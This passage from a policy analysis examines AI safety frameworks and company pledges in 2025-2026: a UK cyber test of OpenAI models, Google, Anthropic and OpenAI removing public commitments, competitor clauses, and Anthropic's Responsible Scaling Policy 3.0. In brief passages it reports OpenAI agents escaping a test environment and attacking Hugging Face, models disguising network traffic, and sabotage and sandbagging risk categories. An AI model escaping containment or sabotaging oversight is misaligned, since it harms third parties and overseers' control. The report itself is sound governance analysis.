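| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Five hours was the model's fastest run. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but not proof, that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would do so twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

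It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved their performance. It is less reasonable as a guide to how well a real company would resist an attack, because the simulated network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

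OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework, and the British results independently support that rating. They do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work, because the institute tested the models with them off. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against risky hacking requests and required extra security checks for wider access.

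## Safety pledges that companies removed from their public pages

Government testers do not check whether developers keep their promises, and outsiders can check only the promises they can read. In 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each removed or reworded a public safety statement that was separate from its safety framework. Journalists, a watchdog group and an academic drew attention to the changes.

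All three changes came after Trump returned to office, so each may have had a political cause. This is most plausible for Google, whose executives cited rivalry between countries. It is less plausible for Anthropic, which reaffirmed the pledges it had deleted, and for OpenAI. OpenAI's new wording dated from 2018, and the company adopted it on its tax form during a restructuring that investors had demanded before the inauguration.

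### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance work

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, describes them as an apparent response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promised not to pursue AI that was "likely to cause harm", and not to "design or deploy" AI tools for weapons or surveillance. Unlike a capability threshold, this promise applied to every model, regardless of its capabilities.

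Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. It now promises "responsible development and deployment", with "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* pointed out that the revised page does not mention weapons. Google added a note to its 2018 post saying it had updated the principles. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote a new post about the update, but Bicheno noted that they did not highlight the missing pledge.

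Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for revising the principles, including AI's rapid evolution since 2018 and the growth of international work on common principles, which Google found encouraging. In their post, they also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security.

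Google's revision came 12 days after Trump made AI dominance national policy and a week before Vance spoke in Paris, and its language suited the new administration. But Biden's officials had also wanted the defence industry to adopt advanced AI, so Google could have looked for military customers under either president. Google had also made the promise during Trump's first term, apparently to calm its staff rather than to head off a law, so a weaker threat of regulation does little to explain why it dropped the promise. If politics mattered, it probably made defence work more attractive or refusing it more awkward. That would also have been a commercial reason, although Manyika and Hassabis explained the change in terms of technology and geopolitics.

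Deleting the list allowed Google to take on weapons and surveillance work but did not commit it to any. The immediate effect was that people had less to hold the company to. An employee who objected to a weapons contract could once have pointed to a rule that it broke. After the revision, the employee would have to argue that the human oversight was not "appropriate" or that the work violated international law, and Google would judge the argument.

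Google tightened its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, so a general retreat from safety cannot explain both changes. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) attributes the new principles to the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, and says the principles still guide its work.

### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

Around the end of February 2025, Anthropic deleted several voluntary commitments from the transparency hub on its website. It had made them to the Biden White House in 2023, and they included pledges to share information about managing AI risks with industry and government, and to research bias and discrimination. The Midas Project spotted the deletion. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, and it left in place its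 Biden-era commitments on reducing AI-generated sexual abuse images.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). His statement meant that the pledges still applied, whether or not Anthropic restored their text to the page. Even without it, the 2023 commitments remained in effect under their own terms.

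Anthropic's choice of what to delete is some evidence of a political motive. Vance had attacked "ideological bias" in Paris, and the British government had removed bias from its testing institute's remit two weeks before Anthropic's deletion. Anthropic took down its pledge on bias and kept the one on sexual abuse images, a subject the British government had just made a priority. The pledge to share information about risks fits this pattern less well, because Trump's officials still sought this information through voluntary testing agreements. Anthropic may also have wanted only to remove a list it had agreed with the previous administration, which would be a political reason to change its web page but not its safeguards.

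Apart from the deletion, Anthropic did not give up on safety to please Washington. Soon afterward, it recommended that the White House keep the AI Safety Institute running, according to All Global News' *Anthropic AI Policy Recommendations to White House*. It also kept its testing agreement with the institute and turned on its ASL-3 safeguards that May. These steps concern testing and security, so they are little evidence of how much Anthropic kept working on bias, which would be harder for outsiders to track.

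Campaigners could still fairly object to the lack of notice. If a company silently deletes a promise, outsiders may struggle to show later that it made one, which could weaken any Federal Trade Commission case over breaking it. Clark's statement reduced that problem by putting the promise back on the record, though only after the Midas Project noticed it was missing.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

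OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the company. Each year the nonprofit files a tax form that asks it to briefly describe its mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) explains that the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. He extracted the statement from every form OpenAI had filed.

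| Year the form covers | What OpenAI wrote about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | It wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Its goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | It kept the 2021 goal and added that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed its latest form, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, on 17 November 2025. The mission on the form is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

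Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed while reading OpenAI's 2024 form that the mission statement no longer included the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but it appears in her own list of the statements only for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier form did mention "safe" AI, so the 2024 form was the first whose mission did not refer to safety.

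OpenAI changed the mission statement on its tax form after the political turn had begun, but the new wording was older. The same sentence opens OpenAI's Charter of principles, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered in April 2018. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from campaigners who opposed the restructuring, also quotes the sentence from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. The company had therefore used one mission statement in its founding documents and another on its tax forms until November 2025, when it changed the form to match.

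In both older public texts, OpenAI put a promise about safety within or immediately after its mission statement. In the Charter, it followed the mission with a promise to attempt to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI". When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm, it said it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". On the tax form, OpenAI kept the mission and left out the promise, although its description of its activities still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

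Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The explanation repeats the 2019 phrase about building safe AGI almost exactly. It seems to describe how OpenAI reworded its mission years earlier, and it includes no specific reason for shortening the mission statement on the tax form in 2025.

### Investors, state officials and OpenAI's restructuring

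The commercial background to the change is much clearer than any political one. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit business, according to Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. It announced a plan to restructure that December, before Trump took office. OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to take part because of its unusual structure. It also pointed to competitors' spending, including up to $65 billion by Meta and $75 billion by Google that year. A company preparing to give investors ordinary shares had an obvious reason to stop describing itself as unconstrained by the need for a return.

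Ebrahim argued that the new mission statement signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. He wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards of the nonprofit and the for-profit company accountable for safety because neither organization's mission includes it. He estimated that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, because it now owns about 26% of the for-profit company.

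That figure describes ownership and not control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed three weeks before Altman signed the tax form, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The agreement also has several terms on safety:

- The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.
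- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company must publish the 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission.

Ebrahim's objection is still partly valid, because the first of these terms makes the mission the only standard for safety decisions, and the mission no longer refers to safety. The Charter's commitments to safe AGI partly fill that gap. State officials secured these terms while the federal government was arguing for lighter rules, so OpenAI came out of the restructuring with new safety obligations as well as a shorter mission statement.

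It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's decisions about models changed when its wording did. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The requests are therefore evidence that the committee uses its power, but they don't show whether it became stricter or more lenient after November 2025.

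The campaigners were more worried about the committee's resources. Its members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and had advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about this. Such failures concern how OpenAI monitors and contains its models, and it is hard to connect them to the word missing from the tax form.

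Ebrahim had also complained that the two boards had almost the same members. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the company named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, called this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

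In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our Principles*. Euronews (2026) compared it with the 2018 Charter and found that both describe a mission to benefit all of humanity, but only the Charter explicitly mentions building AGI safely. The first of the new principles is to resist concentrating power in the hands of a few. The Charter makes a much more demanding promise, that OpenAI will stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still intends to keep this promise and to explain what it has done to prepare.

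## Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards because of rivals

A competitor clause lets a company change its safeguards because of what other developers do. Anthropic wrote one in September 2023 and a much broader one in October 2024, both before the political turn. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a safety-conscious rival, but it did not say how it would respond to a careless one until April 2025, three months into the Trump administration. That month, it added a clause to its safety framework that allowed it to lower its own safeguards in response, with more conditions than Anthropic had set.

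### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the 2023 beta. It covered only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would closely track a capability only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas met these criteria. OpenAI listed the other areas it still wanted to study as research categories and set no capability thresholds for them.

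| Risk | 2023 beta | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| AI that improves itself | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked |
| AI that acts alone for long periods or copies itself | Part of "model autonomy" | Research categories |
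| AI that hides its abilities in tests or undermines safeguards | No category | Research categories |

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" grades, which it said had played no practical part in its work. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI needed safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI needed safeguards during development. The company had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

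OpenAI also changed how it judged its safeguards. It called the beta's second round of grades flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately in a written report. The test for release became whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI lets rivals' conduct influence it.

The removal of persuasion looks the most political of these changes, because the administration was complaining about censorship at the time. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI argued in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations.

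Some evidence counts against the political explanation. Anthropic had already left persuasion out of its commitments in October 2024 because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI's framework also mentions the company's support for Florida and California bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, and the administration later tried to block state AI laws. OpenAI has since covered "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets Californian and European rules.

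### OpenAI's clause, condition by condition

The competitor clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk", a term for the danger that one model adds to what already exists. OpenAI considers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It argues that this would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI could then lower its requirements in that area, on four conditions:

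1. It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
2. It must judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

The facts about a rival's model would be fairly easy to confirm if anyone can use it, but much harder if the rival has built it and not released it. The framework covers both cases, though the summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only releases. OpenAI did not specify what evidence would be enough or require an outsider to check it. As under the beta version of the framework, the chief executive would decide, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

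The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and 80 of them would find a rival's unfiltered model. The other 20 would try only OpenAI's model, where filters stop them. If OpenAI removed its filters, the number of people getting help would rise from 80 to 100, or 25%. If 99 would have found the rival's model, the rise would be about 1%. Nobody can measure these numbers, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate the increase as small. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive in Anthropic's 2024 clause.

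The reasoning also fits some dangers better than others. A person planning an attack can choose between models, so one company's filters are less useful when another company has none. But OpenAI's clause also covers AI that improves itself, and a rival's failure to control its model doesn't make OpenAI's model easier to control.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards as long as they remain stronger than its rival's, so the minimum depends on the rival. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and its rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any filter would meet the condition. Because the clause includes Critical models, it could also weaken OpenAI's pause commitment, its promise to halt development of those models.

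OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how rivals protect their models. OpenAI sets no minimum level of safeguards for this step and does not specifically commit to announcing the step's effect, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

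OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the High level for biological and chemical weapons by measuring the help it gives against the tools available in 2021, not against rivals' models. A rival's release therefore cannot lower this rating, though it can lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient.

### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic's first clause, in September 2023, was narrow. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI was useful in stopping the catastrophe. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

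In the same document, Anthropic accepted that a model might need fewer safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information available from other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Thirteen months later, Anthropic put a broader clause in a footnote. Under it, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and if this posed a serious risk to the world. The clause no longer required an emergency or consultation with governments. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

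The footnote set no minimum level of safeguards. It was attached to the rule that the board must approve changes to the policy, so the board would presumably have had to approve any reduction. Williams and Freund call it an "escape clause" that made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they treat it as part of the policy that lasted until February 2026.

That month Anthropic rewrote the policy, partly because of the political climate, and moved its treatment of rivals into an appendix. As Williams and Freund explain, the company had previously started from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more in certain circumstances. Anthropic lists three:

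- If Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models until it does.
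- If one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic also set rules for using a rival's behaviour to justify its own. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, must approve the report. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and it kept that sentence in the July 2026 version.

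### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives a reason for holding back on safeguards but sets no rules for when it may do so. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem", since one company's protections do much less good if others do not adopt them. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that certain safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The company kept this passage in version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026 without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

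Meta and xAI have less need for a separate clause about rivals, because Meta's threshold already depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and xAI only lists safeguards that it "may utilize".

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Public notice | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help stop it | A "compelling case", after consulting governments | As far as possible | None |
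| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | No standard set | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | OpenAI acknowledges the change | More protective than the rival |
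| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No formal trigger | No standard set | No duty in the passage | None in the passage |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Duty to delay highly capable models applies only if Anthropic leads or all such rivals are safe | "Clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals | A published comparison, if Anthropic relies on one | ASL-3 protections |

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Hasty releases a model with no filters that can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. The other companies each have a similarly capable model ready for release, and their customers complain that the companies' filters also block harmless biology questions.

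OpenAI could test Hasty's model, confirm that it was High and loosen its own safeguards for biology, though not for cyberattacks. For example, it might keep training its model to refuse dangerous requests but switch off the monitoring that catches people who get around the refusals. It would still have to announce the change and argue that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's answer would depend on the year:

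- Under the 2023 policy, it would have to keep its safeguards. Hasty is careless, but one dangerous product is probably not an imminent global catastrophe, and weaker filters on Claude would not help stop it.
- Under the 2024 policy, it could lower its safeguards as far as its board allowed, provided it considered Hasty a serious risk to the world. It would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become and press Washington to act.
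- Under the 2026 policy, it would keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of Hasty. If a later Claude could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon, Anthropic would extend protections at least that strong to more uses. It would not have to meet the higher standard of security that it recommends for the whole industry.

Google DeepMind could argue that its filters did little to protect society while Hasty's model was available, but in its passage on industry-wide adoption it does not specify what it could then do. Meta might decide that its model did not "uniquely" enable an attack that Hasty's already made possible. Under Meta's policy, the model would then never have crossed the threshold, so Meta would have no reduction in safeguards to announce. xAI could drop a listed safeguard without mentioning Hasty.

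Anthropic's 2024 clause and Meta's threshold, if Meta read it that way, give a company the most freedom in this case. Anthropic's current policy gives it less freedom to weaken protections against known biological weapons than its 2024 policy did, though Anthropic now promises less about future models.

### Whether the political turn produced these clauses

The change of administration cannot explain all of these clauses, since Anthropic published its broad clause before the election. Google DeepMind and Meta published theirs in early February 2025, when the new administration was two weeks old, so they had probably drafted much of the wording earlier.

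OpenAI's clause is the most likely to reflect political influence, because the company had more time to react. But the reasons it gave for revising the framework were stronger models, more frequent releases, a growing number of developers and its own experience, none of which is political. It also said that it modeled its reports on Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. OpenAI may also have taken the idea of a competitor clause from Anthropic, though it does not say so.

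Commercial pressure is a more likely cause of OpenAI's revision than a friendlier government. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI also set more conditions on lowering its safeguards than Anthropic had under Biden, which is hard to explain if it was mainly taking advantage of the change in government.

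Politics could still affect how often companies have grounds to use these clauses, because the administration opposed binding rules that would have restrained careless rivals. Its opposition also made the lobbying for regulation that Anthropic promised in 2024 less likely to succeed. The political turn therefore did more to increase the chance that a company could use a competitor clause than to get companies to adopt such clauses.

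### The race to the bottom

Critics object that a competitor clause lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, which says the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The report included a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic made much the same objection in 2023, when it refused to treat other companies' models as an excuse for its own.

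OpenAI answers with the conditions that immediately follow that sentence in its announcement, saying it will stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom. This is a partial answer. If every company followed OpenAI's rule, none could fall below the least careful developer, so safeguards would not keep falling indefinitely, but all of them could lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

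The rule also depends on a company knowing how well its rivals protect their models. Anthropic admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. OpenAI would face the same difficulty, especially with a model that a rival had not released.

A better defence of the clauses is that they are honest. A company that expects to abandon a strict promise under pressure serves the public better by saying so in advance and setting conditions. Williams and Freund make a similar argument for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's clause than for Anthropic's footnote, which many readers of the 2024 policy missed or ignored. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and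 did not correct it.

There is no public record of a company invoking any of these clauses. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI has not invoked its clause and that Anthropic has not invoked its 2024 footnote, since both companies promised some public acknowledgement. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's routine comparison with rivals, or about Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording, because a company could rely on those without telling anyone.

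Anthropic could have used the footnote in February 2026 but rewrote its policy instead. In July 2026 it still said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

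## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which names the political climate as a reason

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause whenever the company could not keep a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons. For most other changes to company policies since January 2025, outsiders have to infer a political motive from timing and wording. It is less clear how much politics mattered to Anthropic's decision, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave it a smaller role than the announcement did.

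### The small revisions of 2025

Anthropic changed the policy twice in the first months of the Trump administration and gave technical reasons both times. In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

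In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which would soon have required it to write tests for ASL-4. It explained that thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak,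 a trick that reliably gets past a model's protections, than through theft.

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The episode fits the explanation that some requirements proved unworkable, a difficulty Anthropic would have faced under any president.

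### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic described its old policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0. Williams and Freund note that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes on its own.

The largest structural change was to separate Anthropic's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for all frontier developers. Several safeguards that the company had promised to adopt alone became recommendations. One was security meant to protect model weights from theft by states, at roughly Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

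| Capability threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic will do itself | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make far deadlier weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND Level 4 security |
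| Having enough access and independence to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Pursue security research, keep central logs of AI development, test models' behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

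The rewrite also added a threshold for sabotage, such as a model working inside an AI company and tampering with the training of its successors. It removed the one for nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously assessed without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals.

The change to the AI research thresholds had a more immediate effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold,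 keeping only the higher one. This removed a requirement that its models were close to triggering, although Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to proceed. An outside reviewer is required only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days.

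The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic said it would avoid making goals easier just because it had missed them.

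### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had only a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

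In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic complained that governments had acted slowly over three years of rapid progress in AI, a period that includes the end of the Biden administration. It also wrote that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon the week of the rewrite, but did not list it among its reasons.

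The remaining reason was that no company could meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The levels above it would have required defending against the most capable states, and RAND had concluded that meeting its own top level, Level 5, would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy.

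These problems reinforced one another. A government that doubted the need for rules was unlikely to act on ambiguous evidence, and without government help the company could not build the strongest safeguards. A more willing government could have provided security expertise and imposed rules on Anthropic's rivals, though it could not have made the biology tests clearer. Clearer evidence might have persuaded a reluctant government to act, as worries about models such as Anthropic's Mythos seem to have done in mid-2026.

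Criticising the political climate was unlikely to win Anthropic favours in Washington, which makes the statement more believable. But it also moved some of the blame away from the company. Anthropic was free to keep its promise and accept the commercial cost, even if the political climate raised that cost.

### How the 2023 plan relied on governments

Anthropic had never expected its own restraint to make AI safe. As it described the plan in 2026, the policy was supposed to work in stages:

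1. The thresholds would push Anthropic's own staff to build safeguards in time.
2. Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
3. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
4. At the highest thresholds, where no company could provide enough protection alone, governments around the world would help.

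The first two stages went fairly well. Anthropic credits the policy for the filters it built for ASL-3. It also counts other developers' frameworks and the laws in California, New York and the European Union as successes, so its complaint about politics mainly concerns the US federal government.

The third stage failed for the reasons Anthropic gave, and the fourth depended on the third. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would help put the safeguards in place. Without that help, it could keep its promises for those levels only by halting its work, possibly for years. Government inaction therefore did the most damage to commitments that Anthropic had not yet had to keep, and had much less effect on the filters and access controls it already ran.

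### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky published a longer, personal explanation on the same day. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the rewrite that February, a few weeks into the Trump administration. He rejected a political explanation for the timing, writing that strong regulation had looked unlikely for some time and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

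One flaw was that the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason to judge its own models leniently. Karnofsky thought a pause would have greatly harmed Anthropic and done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

The policy also made planning difficult. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no realistic way to build the matching safeguards in that time. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements that would fall short. By contrast, he considered the ASL-3 target difficult but achievable, and many departments worked together to reach it. The Roadmap was his attempt to set more goals of that kind.

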